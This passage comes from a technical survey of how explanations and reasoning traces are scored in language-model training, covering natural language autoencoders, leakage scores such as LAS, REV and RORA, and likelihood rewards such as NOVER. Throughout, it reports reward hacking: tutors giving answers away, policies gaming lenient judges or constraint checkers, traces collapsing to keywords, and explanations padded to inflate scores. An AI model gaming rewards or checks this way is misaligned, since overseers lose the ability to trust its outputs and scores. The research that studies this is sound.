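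Šekrst and Geld agree with Anthropic's advice to confirm important descriptions by other methods, but argue that these methods are missing in the cases that matter most. Researchers could check the language-switching hypothesis by searching the training data. But for a hidden goal or deliberate deception, researchers know the truth only in models where they planted the behaviour, and an auditor of a production model has no such record to check a description against.

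### What keeps the words in place

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on starting both models with ordinary English to keep explanations meaningful, and they do not claim that reconstruction guarantees meaning. The four-message example shows why this starting point should help. If only the verbalizer swapped "believes" and "doubts", the reconstructor would get the sign of the second number wrong every time, and the FVE would fall from 0.96 to −0.64. Both models would have to switch conventions together to avoid this loss, which is unlikely to happen through small training steps.

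This protects words that both models already use consistently. If the warm-started verbalizer chooses between "believes" and "doubts" at random, training has no established meaning to preserve, although the reconstructor's knowledge of English may favour the usual one. Claims about internal processing are especially likely to start as guesses, because Claude Opus 4.5 could only guess at them in the warm-start summaries.

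Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the starting descriptions matter. They started one NLA from Claude's ordinary guesses and another from guesses that they had asked Claude to make badly. They counted a statement as plausible if it was true, such as a statement that a passage about greyhounds concerned dogs. The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, which Denamganaï gives as 0.70 and 0.68, but their descriptions were very different:

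| Starting guesses | Plausible statements at the start | Plausible statements after training | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately bad | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

This result partly supports Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, because the NLA with the better start still made about ten times as many plausible statements after training. But it also means the difference in truthfulness came from the starting guesses, and the final FVE barely reflects it. The better NLA lost nearly two thirds of its plausibility during training, so a good start didn't preserve the truth of its statements.

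The KL penalty also discourages relabelling. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer uses the right word, "believes" or "doubts", 95% of the time. Reversing those probabilities produces a KL divergence of 2.65 nats, while keeping them produces none. The full training reward therefore favours the original convention, even though the reconstruction score doesn't. But the penalty compares the verbalizer's wording with its earlier wording, not with the facts. If the earlier version gave each word a 50% probability, always choosing the right word and always choosing the wrong one both produce a divergence of 0.69 nats. The penalty also doesn't correct a fluent false claim that the earlier version would have made.

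Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough optimization would produce text that only the reconstructor can interpret, although they haven't seen this in their runs. Such private conventions don't appear to explain Denamganaï's poor results with close rivals, since swapping in a reconstructor from another NLA did not account for the failure.

A score that can't guarantee meaning may still be a useful guide to it. Denamganaï's propositions compare relabelled versions of the same NLA, and Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and readability may rise together in the NLAs that training actually produces. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the score was a reliable guide only early in training, so researchers need other evidence to tell whether the score is still reliable at a given point.

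For claims about internal states, Denamganaï suggests creating the state so that its presence is known. For example, researchers could steer a model's activations in two ways without changing the transcript, then test whether a reader can tell from the descriptions which change they made. A reader with only the transcript could do no better than guess. Such tests would have to cover the kinds of claims that auditors want to rely on. In the four-message example, identifying "medical" and "legal" correctly every time would be no evidence that "believes" and "doubts" had not been swapped.

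## Whether the scores reward reasons or restated answers

An explainer can raise its score most easily by stating the answer. Suppose a car that won't start has one of four equally common faults: (A) a flat battery, (B) an empty tank, (C) a failed starter motor or (D) a blown fuse. A mechanic knows that the starter motor has failed, but a colleague gives each fault a probability of 0.25. The table shows how much three possible notes from the mechanic might change the colleague's probabilities, and the log-ratio score each note would receive.

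| Note | Colleague's probability for C | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "The headlights are bright, the tank is half full, and turning the key only produces a click" | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| "Solenoid, relay, starter wiring" | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| "The answer is C" | 0.99 | 1.38 |

No note can score more than log 4, or 1.39 nats, and a note that only names the fault scores almost that much. Even a colleague with perfect probabilities would not fix this, because "The answer is C" would then score the full 1.39 nats. Adding the mechanic's observations to the answer would raise the score by at most 0.01 nats.

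Group-relative training makes this worse because it compares the notes with one another, giving them advantages of about −1.3, 0.1 and 1.2. The observations get the negative advantage, so the update makes the mechanic less likely to write them, even though they more than triple the probability of the right answer.

Leakage scores this well only if the explainer knows the answer. Suppose the mechanic's diagnosis is right 80% of the time, and the colleague is 99% confident in whatever diagnosis the mechanic states. Each wrong diagnosis then scores −4.32 nats, and the average falls to 0.24. Observations that leave the colleague 80% confident, matching the mechanic's accuracy, average 0.67. The incentive to leak the answer is therefore strongest when the explainer has seen it or can work it out without writing anything down.

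Tutoring is such a case, since the tutor can usually solve the problem. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trains a tutor model with a reward for a student model's success. Without a penalty for leaking answers, the tutor maximised that success by giving them away. With a weak penalty, it often stated solutions or offered fragments such as "2+3=?", even when prompted not to. A stronger penalty reduced leakage but lowered the student's success.

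### Early attempts to subtract leakage

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers proposed several scores meant to credit reasons but not restated answers. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because they relied on models such as Google's T5, which are weak by current standards. Except in one training experiment in 2020, the researchers scored explanations that people or models had already written.

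Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, asked how much an explanation helps a scorer predict another model's output. They counted an explanation as leaking if the scorer could predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. They then measured the benefit of explanations separately in the leaking and non-leaking groups:

benefit = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question only

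LAS = ½ × (benefit among leaking explanations + benefit among non-leaking explanations)

By this test, about 85% of human explanations leaked on one set of commonsense questions, and about 97% leaked on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues gave the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight so that leaking explanations would not dominate the average, but they did not conclude that those explanations were bad. When 97% leak, each non-leaking explanation counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined. A bare answer still gets a large benefit within the leaking group.

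Crowd workers' ratings had the same problem. On both tasks, the best predictor of these ratings was whether the scorer could get the answer from the explanation alone.

Later scores used usable information, which depends on what a particular family of predictors, V, can do with a text. If C is what the reader already has, the definitions are

H_V(Y|C) = the lowest average of −log f(y|C) that any predictor f in V can reach

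usable information in Z = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C,Z)

In practice, researchers fine-tune one model to predict the target from C and another to predict it from C and Z, then compare them. Unlike mutual information, this measure can reward working out what the question already determines.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, chose C to be a *vacuous* explanation b, which merely combines the question and answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is

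REV = log g(y|b,z) − log g′(y|b)

where g and g′ are the two fine-tuned models. An explanation that only repeats b should score about zero. On a set of commonsense questions called ECQA, vacuous explanations did score low on REV and high on LAS. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters, while LAS did not.

REV's weakness is that b already names the answer. A model that finds the answer in b assigns y a probability of 1, so log g′(y|b) is zero and no explanation can score above zero. REV works only to the extent that its model fails to find the answer in the restatement. REV also rewards explanations that support a wrong answer. Explanations from the language models GPT-3 and LaMDA had average scores of 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%.

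Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to make the scorer ignore the leak. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a very simple model to guess the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on. A model too simple to follow an argument probably relies on giveaways.
2. Mask those words and have another model fill the gaps once for each possible answer. An explanation that said "True" now has one version that says "True" and another that says "False", while the correct answer stays the same.
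3. Train the scorer on all the versions, with a penalty if it could do better on any one version by making its predictions more or less confident.

The training loss in the last step is

sum over versions e of [loss on e + λ × (slope of that loss as the predictions are scaled)²]

Since the giveaway words no longer match the correct answer, the scorer has to predict it from the rest of the explanation. RORA is the scorer's log-probability for the answer given the question and explanation, minus the log-probability from a separate model that sees only the question.

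The team tested the scores on yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanations list relevant facts, for example that people can ride horses. The plain score uses RORA's formula without the three steps.

| Score | Facts | Facts plus "The answer is True" | Question and answer restated | "The answer is True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
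| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The plain score behaves as the garage example predicts. A bare answer scores 0.673 nats, close to the 0.69 nats between a coin toss and certainty, and adding the facts does not raise the score. RORA scores the facts nearly the same with or without the answer, and scores the bare answer much lower. On ECQA, where every question has its own options, REV also scored bare answers and restatements well below human explanations. LAS scored bare answers highest, at 0.506, compared with 0.365 for human explanations.

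RORA also ranked explanations written by four language models in the same order as people did. But it has to retrain its models for each collection of explanations. It finds leaks by looking for words that give away the answer across the whole collection, so an explainer in training could avoid detection by switching to other words. If λ is too large, the scorer stops learning from the reasons too, and all scores fall towards zero. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't check whether the explanation is factual.

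### When naming the class beats every real explanation

Stronger language models have not solved the problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of classifiers that sort short texts, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. The scorer reads a description of the task, usually with 20 examples of the classifier's output, and predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts. The researchers chose texts so that the classifier mislabeled about half of them, so a scorer that always gave the correct class would get only about 0.5.

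They compared three kinds of explanation:

- **Concepts** are patterns inside the classifier, described by the words that activate them most.
- **Attributions** show how much each word in a text contributed to the output.
- **Rationales** are justifications in ordinary prose, which another language model wrote.

The tests covered six datasets and four scorers with up to 15 billion parameters. For three of the scorers, concepts generally raised the score by only one to three points out of 100. Attributions helped one scorer significantly, and rationales did not reliably help any. The fourth scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, usually did worse with explanations.

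Poché and colleagues suspect that the scorers mostly solved the classification task themselves. Given only the task description and class names, the scorers exceeded 0.7 on several datasets. Even a scorer that matched all the classifier's correct outputs would need to match at least 40% of its errors to reach 0.7, so the scorers and classifiers probably make some of the same mistakes. Adding examples or explanations left most predictions unchanged, and predictions from different prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time. On IMDB film reviews, the scorers mostly gave the correct sentiment and matched the classifier only about half the time. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

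The quality of an explanation sometimes made no difference. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class, but both averaged 0.712. Explanations helped most on sets of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the scorer did less well on its own.

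One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the scorer has to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". To test this, the team added an explanation that only names the class. It links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon" but contains nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

With class names hidden, this explanation scored highest, 0.022 above the best real method and 0.138 above no explanation. With the names visible, its score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.002, which was not significant. Its high score therefore came from revealing the class names the researchers had hidden.

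This casts doubt on the real methods' scores as well. With names hidden, the best method scored 0.116 higher than giving no explanation, while no two methods differed by more than about 0.02 when the names were visible. Much of the larger gain could come from words that reveal which class is which. Removing class names from the explanations would not be enough, because "teeth" identifies the dentists almost as well. But the classifier may also rely on "teeth", which would make the word both a leak and a good explanation.

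Poché and colleagues recommend including a label-naming explanation in every such comparison, using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and reporting results for several scorers. They did not test scorers that reason before answering, which might use explanations better. They also did not train an explainer, so their result shows which text would earn the highest reward but not how quickly training would find it.

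### Penalties for leaking during training

Hase and colleagues had already tried penalising leakage during training in 2020. They trained explainers to help the scorer when it had the question, but not when it had the explanation alone. With α setting the balance, the objective was

α × log q(y|x,z) − (1 − α) × log q(y|z)

On the commonsense questions, this lowered one explainer's leakage from 86% to 75%. LAS changed significantly in only one of four comparisons, improving from −15.8 to −10.1. A reinforcement learning version was unstable.

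The penalty also gives a disguised answer a higher score than reasons that a reader can understand without the question. Suppose α is ½ and the question includes the list of four faults. "The starter motor has failed" scores zero because it identifies the fault just as well without the question. The mechanic's observations score little for the same reason. "It's the third fault on the list" identifies the fault only to a reader who has the list, so it scores 0.69 nats.

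Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, use a different penalty for a *refiner*, a model that rewrites questions so that other models can solve them more easily. The refiner earns 1 when the other model answers correctly. It loses 1 if the rewritten question x′ makes the reference answer too predictable to a judge model:

penalty if perplexity(y|x) / perplexity(y|x′) > 5

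A fivefold fall in perplexity means the answer's average log-probability per token has risen by about 1.61 nats. The penalty therefore applies to large gains in the same quantity that likelihood rewards are used to maximise. It also misses leaks when the answer was already fairly predictable. In the four-fault example, "The answer is C" lowers the perplexity from 4 to 1.01, a ratio of 3.96, so there is no penalty.

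The penalty works better on mathematics, where the answer is usually hard to guess. The team planted answers in some rewritten questions and checked how many the test caught. At a threshold of 4, it caught 87% of them, and 97% of its flags were correct. At a threshold of 10, it caught only half. The test also caught paraphrased answers, such as a statement that the answer equals 2³ − 1.

Without the penalty, accuracy on held-out questions rose quickly early in training and then declined. The refiner never sees the reference answer, so any answer it inserts is its own and may be wrong. Removing the penalty lowered final accuracy by a modest 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points across three models and two benchmarks, though Zhou and colleagues warn that leakage leads to catastrophic failure with new models.

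### Where a reason ends and the answer begins

One of the refiner's test cases shows why leakage is hard to define. The problem is to count the real solutions of p(p(x)) = 0 when p(x) = x³ − 3x + 1, and the answer is 7. One planted hint includes the fact that p has three real roots and ends with 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. This hint lowered the answer's perplexity from 35.8 to 1.8, and the penalty flagged it as a leak.

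But this is also how a mathematician would explain the answer. The expression is zero whenever p(x) equals one of p's three roots. The curve reaches two of those values at three points each and the third at one point, so there are seven solutions. Flagging the hint is reasonable for a refiner, whose job is to clarify the question without solving it, but the same rule would exclude a good explanation.

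Deleting the last line of a proof does not solve the problem, because the line before it often gives away the answer too. Without "= 7", the hint still ends in 3 + 3 + 1. Deleting more lines removes more of the reasoning, and a capable scorer may still work out the answer from what remains. By Hase and colleagues' test, any proof complete enough to read without the question counts as leaking the answer. The scorer's final probability therefore can't be used to tell a proof from a bare answer.

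The order of the text gives more to work with. In a derivation, the reader can see the answer coming before it appears. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, build this into the reward for an explainer that sees both the question and the solution. One part of the reward is a student model's log-probability for the solution after reading the explanation. They recognise that repeating the solution would raise this part, so they subtract a second term:

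reward = student's log-probability for the solution − λ × KL(explainer ‖ student)

For each token of the explanation, the KL term compares the predictions of the explainer, which has seen the solution, with those of the student, which has not. In the garage example, suppose the mechanic is 99% sure to write "C" next. If "C" comes first in the note, the colleague gives it a probability of 25%, and the divergence is 1.32 nats. If it comes after the observations, the colleague gives it 80%, and the divergence is 0.18 nats. Both terms combine an average over tokens with the worst single token, so one sudden jump isn't averaged away in a long explanation.

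Cetin and colleagues then trained new models on the explanations. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 49.5% on three hard benchmarks, compared with 46.6% for a student trained on reasoning traces from much larger models. The benchmark problems have different answers from the training problems, so the explanations must have taught the student something more general than the training answers. This could include a useful format as well as better reasoning.

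The same idea gives a simple test for finished traces. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the *answer-first rate* as the share of traces that state the correct answer in their first 20%. On new problems, students had rates of 45% to 49% if they were trained on traces by writers who could see the answer, and about 36% if the writers could not see it. The second group also solved more problems. The test can't classify a single trace reliably, because an early mention of the answer might be a guess that the model later checks, or an unrelated use of the same number.

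Tests of order detect a sudden answer better than they detect keyword stuffing. After "solenoid, relay, starter wiring", the colleague already gives C a probability of 90%, so stating C produces a divergence of only 0.07 nats, less than stating it after the honest observations does. The KL term discourages keyword stuffing only if the colleague would not have expected the keywords.

Another way to separate reasons from answers is to test the reader on a different problem. Knowing what a click and bright headlights mean helps with the next car in a way that knowing this car's starter has failed does not. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, train tutors this way. A student model with fixed weights discusses one problem with the tutor, then attempts a variant with new numbers or a new story. During the test, the student can see its own messages from the conversation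 but not the tutor's. The tutor's reward is the student's improvement on the variant over its success rate before tutoring, divided by the largest improvement possible.

Stating the solution no longer raises this reward, but the tutor still gave it away in 61% of conversations when trained on the improvement alone. The student's simulated improvement was the same as with the full method. Macina and colleagues explain that training leaves a habit in place if it doesn't lower the reward. They therefore use a language model to check each conversation and give the tutor a fixed penalty if it makes a factual mistake or gives away the solution. Leaving the student only work that the model classes as trivial also counts as giving away the solution.

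## What likelihood rewards do to reasoning traces

A likelihood reward scores a trace only by its effect on the likelihood of the reference answer, so the trace doesn't have to be long, readable or even a piece of reasoning. In *NOVER*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) saw training on such a reward fail when traces either grew long and garbled or shrank to a few tokens, such as a keyword naming the subject of the question.

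### NOVER and the curse of proxy

NOVER trains language models on tasks whose answers are hard to check, such as open-ended questions, translation and story writing. Its reward starts from the *reasoning perplexity* of the reference answer, where lower is better:

reasoning perplexity = exp(−(average log-probability per answer token) / N)

N = max(1, 1 + log(number of tokens in the trace))

Without N, this would be the ordinary perplexity of the answer after the trace. Liu and colleagues include N to reduce perplexity's length bias. But N grows with the trace, so a long trace gets a better score than a short one that predicts the answer equally well. If the answer's log-probability averages −1 per token, its reasoning perplexity is 1.20 after a trace of 100 tokens and 1.13 after a trace of 1,000. The longer trace would still tie with the shorter one if it lowered the log-probability of each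 answer token by 0.41 nats.

The team calls the two failures *reasoning explosion* and *reasoning collapse*. It argues that both happen because the scorer stops matching the model as training changes the model, a form of reward hacking it calls the *curse of proxy*. The normalization may also have encouraged explosion, although the team didn't test this in its ablations (experiments that leave out parts of a method). The normalization should have discouraged collapse, because a two-token trace can beat a 100-token trace only by cutting the answer's average negative log-probability to less than a third. The one-word traces look like keyword stuffing, since the name of a discipline raises the probability the scorer gives to that discipline's vocabulary.

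NOVER combines several remedies, including *synchronization*, which keeps the scorer up to date. The scorer starts as a copy of the model, and every 100 steps NOVER moves the scorer's weights a tenth of the way towards the model's current weights.

*Ranking* replaces each trace's perplexity with its rank among the traces for the same question. With eight traces, the best gets a reward of 1, the next gets 7/8, and so on. On questions with an objectively correct answer, only the best trace gets a reward. Liu and colleagues introduced ranking because gains in perplexity varied so widely between examples that they made training unstable.

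A trace's *efficiency reward* is the share of the other traces in its group that are both longer and worse at predicting the answer, as measured by perplexity. A short trace that predicts the answer badly receives no efficiency reward, and neither does the longest trace in the group. The program gives the ranking and efficiency rewards only when the output marks off its trace and answer correctly, so garbled outputs usually receive zero.

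| Version of NOVER | What happened to the length of the outputs |
|---|---|
| Ranking and a separate reward for correct format | Explosion or collapse |
| The same, with synchronization | Much more stable, with occasional explosions |
| Efficiency reward and format condition, without synchronization | Repeated failures, each followed by partial recovery |
| All of these together | Stable for more than 200,000 steps |

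All four versions use ranking, so ranking alone doesn't prevent either failure. Synchronization made the largest difference by itself, which supports the idea that an outdated scorer was part of the problem.

These ablations measure length, but a trace's content can change even when its length is stable. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort traces from different stages of training into six patterns. At first, most traces broke the problem into steps. Later, a growing share stated facts or conclusions. The team interprets this as skipping redundant steps, but a drift towards stating the answer would look much the same. The traces still helped the model, whose 7-billion-parameter version averaged 47.3% over seven datasets, compared with 38.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers.

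Using a language model as the judge caused worse problems. On a set of web questions, a model trained with NOVER scored 36.6%, while the same model trained against a lenient judge scored 3.8% because it learned to offer vague ideas that the judge accepted. Training against a model built specifically to check answers raised the score to 30.0%, but the policy sometimes wrote only the first steps of a calculation, which the checker then completed.

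### Traces that shrink to nothing

Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw traces collapse on general instructions as well as on proofs. The table gives the average trace length in tokens, including about five for the markers around the trace.

| Model and data | Untrained | Probability reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 314 | 299 |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 429 | 381 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 355 | 340 | 437 |
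| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 218 | 481 | 533 |
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 470 | 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 225 | 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 59 | 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 17 |

The log-probability reward shortened the traces early in training. They later grew back on the two sets of math problems with short answers, but not on proofs or general instructions. The probability reward produced long traces on proofs, but the models learned almost nothing there. Rewarding the mean token probability, as RLPR does, also cut the traces to between 9 and 15 tokens on the long-form tasks, so the logarithm isn't the only cause.

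To find out why the traces began to shorten, the team sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions. Among traces for the same question, longer ones tended to make the reference answer less likely. Training compares traces for the same question, so it favoured short traces from the beginning. Pooling all the proof questions hid this pattern and gave a slightly positive correlation between trace length and answer likelihood. The untrained models also predicted an answer better when it came straight after the question than when there was a trace in between.

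Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three ways to keep the traces:

- A stronger KL penalty preserved their length but made the reference answers less likely.
- A penalty for every token below a minimum length, which they set at between 100 and 500 tokens, had the same effect.
- A *warm start* first trained the model to predict answers that followed its own traces, without training the traces themselves. The traces then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the proofs were no easier to predict than after fine-tuning with no trace.

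They offer two tentative explanations. One is that long traces take longer to improve because a single reward covers hundreds of tokens, most of which had little to do with the result. Short traces would then do better early on and lose their advantage later, as happened on the math problems. But this doesn't explain why the probability reward caused no early dip there, and it suggests that the length penalty should have helped. The other is that a model can do the necessary reasoning inside its layers while it produces a long answer, but a short answer has too few tokens for that. They suggest testing this with answers of intermediate length.

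### Did the lost traces matter?

A trace might disappear because reasoning doesn't help, or because training didn't produce reasoning that would. The warm start supports the first interpretation for these models and this amount of training, since the traces that remained had no measurable benefit.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with rewards for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzles and other reasoning tasks, once with traces and once without. On some tasks, cutting a trace short barely changed the model's answer, and another model couldn't work out an answer from the trace without seeing the question. On these tasks, training with traces gave accuracy about 5 points lower than training without them, but on the rest it gave accuracy 18 points higher. In one extreme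 case, a trained Llama model's entire trace for a logic puzzle was "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from its instructions.

But the same study shows that reasoning can still help on tasks where a model's own traces are useless. For eight tasks with poor traces, the team fine-tuned Qwen on up to 512 worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. Accuracy then reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% without any. Some of the gain may come from knowledge in the solutions, but the model's answers also depended much more on its traces. The warm start used by Kwiatkowski and colleagues could not have had this effect, because it used only traces their models already wrote.

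NOVER has the same limit. On questions about what someone thought of a conversation they had missed, it scored 23.4%, compared with 29.7% for fine-tuning on the answers. The untrained model rarely generated traces that included the possibility that such a question might have no answer, so there were few good traces to reward.

Training can also shorten traces that were helping. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether user queries were sensitive, rewarding it for matching human labels. They measured macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Before this training, the model scored 0.805 with a trace and 0.748 without one. Training cut the traces from about 300 tokens to 170, and the score fell to 0.749.

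When the researchers gave a bonus for longer traces only if the answer was correct, the score rose to 0.851, with traces of about 980 tokens. Rewarding length regardless of correctness produced gibberish and a score of 0.210. Penalizing traces below a target length produced filler and a score of 0.760. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the same form of penalty, so their result doesn't rule out a better way of preserving traces. Proofs have no simple check for correctness, but a program could reward length only when the model predicts the answer better with the trace than without it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use this comparison in RLP.

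The likelihood of a long answer may also be a poor measure of a trace's value. The scorer predicts each token of a proof from the trace and the proof's earlier steps, so a trace could supply the key idea and still improve the prediction of only a few tokens. Suppose a trace raises the log-probability of five tokens in a 300-token proof by one nat each, but lowers that of the other 295 by 0.02 nats each because its style differs from the proof's. The total falls by 0.9 nats, so training discourages the trace. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) treats how to combine token probabilities in long answers as a central design question for these rewards.

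Long traces weaken the reward signal even when the answers are short. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on two multiple-choice benchmarks, the reference answer's probability became worse at separating traces with right final answers from those with wrong ones as traces lengthened. Rewards within a group of traces also became more alike, leaving group-relative training with less to learn from. The paper's mathematical argument assumes that differences between individual traces fade with length, which is close to its conclusion, so the measurements are better evidence. Its proposed method avoids questions likely to produce groups with similar rewards and penalizes needlessly long traces. The method beat RLPR on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4.0 points.

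The disappearance of traces in the Meta study is therefore best read as showing only that the traces these 3-billion-parameter models wrote didn't help them predict the wording of the reference answers within the available training. Reasoning may still help with proofs, as JEPO's eventual gains suggest.

### Repetition when the response itself is scored

With a likelihood reward for traces, the model can't change the reference answer to make it easier to predict. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested a reward without this restriction, based on the likelihood of text the model writes itself.

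They were trying to fix a problem with instructions such as "use an emoji at the end of every sentence". A program can check that constraint but not whether the response answers the request. When told to include exactly five numbers, for instance, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. The researchers therefore added a bonus for responses that a frozen copy of the original model found likely given the request without its constraint:

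reward = share of constraints met + 0.1 × exp(average log-probability of the response's tokens)

The bonus applied only if the response met at least one constraint. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints met | Quality | Average log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
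| With the likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| With a bounded bonus | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The bonus made responses long and repetitive. The proportion of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%. Repetition increases the bonus because a language model assigns a higher probability to a phrase that has just appeared several times. If a response contains 100 ordinary tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, adding 300 repeated tokens at −0.1 raises the average to −0.45.

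The constraint reward alone had already reduced quality to 2.16, so the likelihood bonus doesn't account for the whole fall. Adding the bonus did not restore quality, and it replaced short, evasive responses with long, repetitive ones. The experiment also doesn't explain NOVER's garbled traces. Repeating a phrase in a trace makes the next repetition more likely, but NOVER scores only the reference answer.

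Yoon and colleagues solved the problem by limiting the reward for likelihood. Before training, they recorded the likelihood of the original model's response to the full instruction and of its response to the request alone. A new response received a fixed bonus if its likelihood fell between these two values, and no reward if it exceeded the higher one. Without that upper limit, quality fell to 3.51. Likelihood was useful for detecting abnormal responses, but maximizing it produced new abnormal responses.

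### Rewarding a trace for its effect on the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tried to stop traces from becoming decorative by rewarding two properties directly. *Causal importance* measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace:

causal importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p)

Here pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model's answer was already fixed before the trace began, causal importance is close to zero.

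*Sufficiency* measures whether the trace is complete enough to follow. The program deletes exact statements of the answer from the trace. GPT-4o-mini then follows the rest of the trace to reach an answer, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

When the reward depended only on correct answers, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Adding either property to the reward generally raised both. Accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended about the same. A model could raise sufficiency by copying the question into its trace, so the team also tested a stricter version of sufficiency that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. The traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, but their language was less varied than after fine-tuning on o3-mini's solutions.

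This is encouraging, but both scores can still be exploited. Causal importance is highest when the answer stays uncertain until the end. Suppose the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.25 before the trace and 0.99 after it, and causal importance is measured at ten evenly spaced points. The score is about 0.13 if the probability rises steadily, as it might in a good derivation, but about 0.32 if the trace is filler until its last line names the answer. The concrete steps in the trained traces suggest that such filler was not common in these experiments.

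Sufficiency has a different weakness, because adding material to a trace rarely makes it less sufficient. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequence without using a language model to estimate the score. In the paper, models explain why an access policy allows or blocks an action by citing features of the situation, such as the user's role. A program can list every minimal set of features that settles the decision, so it can calculate exactly how sufficient an explanation is and how many of its cited features are relevant.

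A 4-billion-parameter model rewarded only for sufficiency learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision. The sufficiency score reached 0.940, while a score that also penalized irrelevant features fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the second score instead raised it to 0.871. Rewarding sufficiency alone did harm in all ten replication runs, though the amount varied widely. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues checked their traces for concrete steps, calculations and varied language, but those checks would not reveal this kind of padding.

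## Whether higher-scoring explanations make truer claims

Those padded explanations included irrelevant but real features of the situation, whereas an NLA's descriptions often contain details that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text reveals someone's real name.

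A *confabulation* is a claim in an explanation that the source text contradicts or does not support. Researchers have measured confabulation best in NLAs, because they can check each description of an activation against the text that produced it. They can't use the text to check claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, which matter more to an auditor.

### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, such as a passage on Korean history. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description it produced into claims, checked them against the text and graded how specific they were. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details. Zhang and Turner, discussing these results, report that 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for details such as quotations. Most false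 claims were still close to the subject. For the passage on Korean history, one description cited a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage doesn't mention.

The team also described the last ten tokens of each text. A claim about the final token was more likely to be true if the descriptions of earlier tokens also made it. In another test, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The results for single claims were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

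During training for reconstruction, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat, while the quality of the writing fell steadily. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do, training should have produced more of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that training doesn't directly encourage confabulation, but note that it doesn't reduce it either.

### Why a false detail can raise the score

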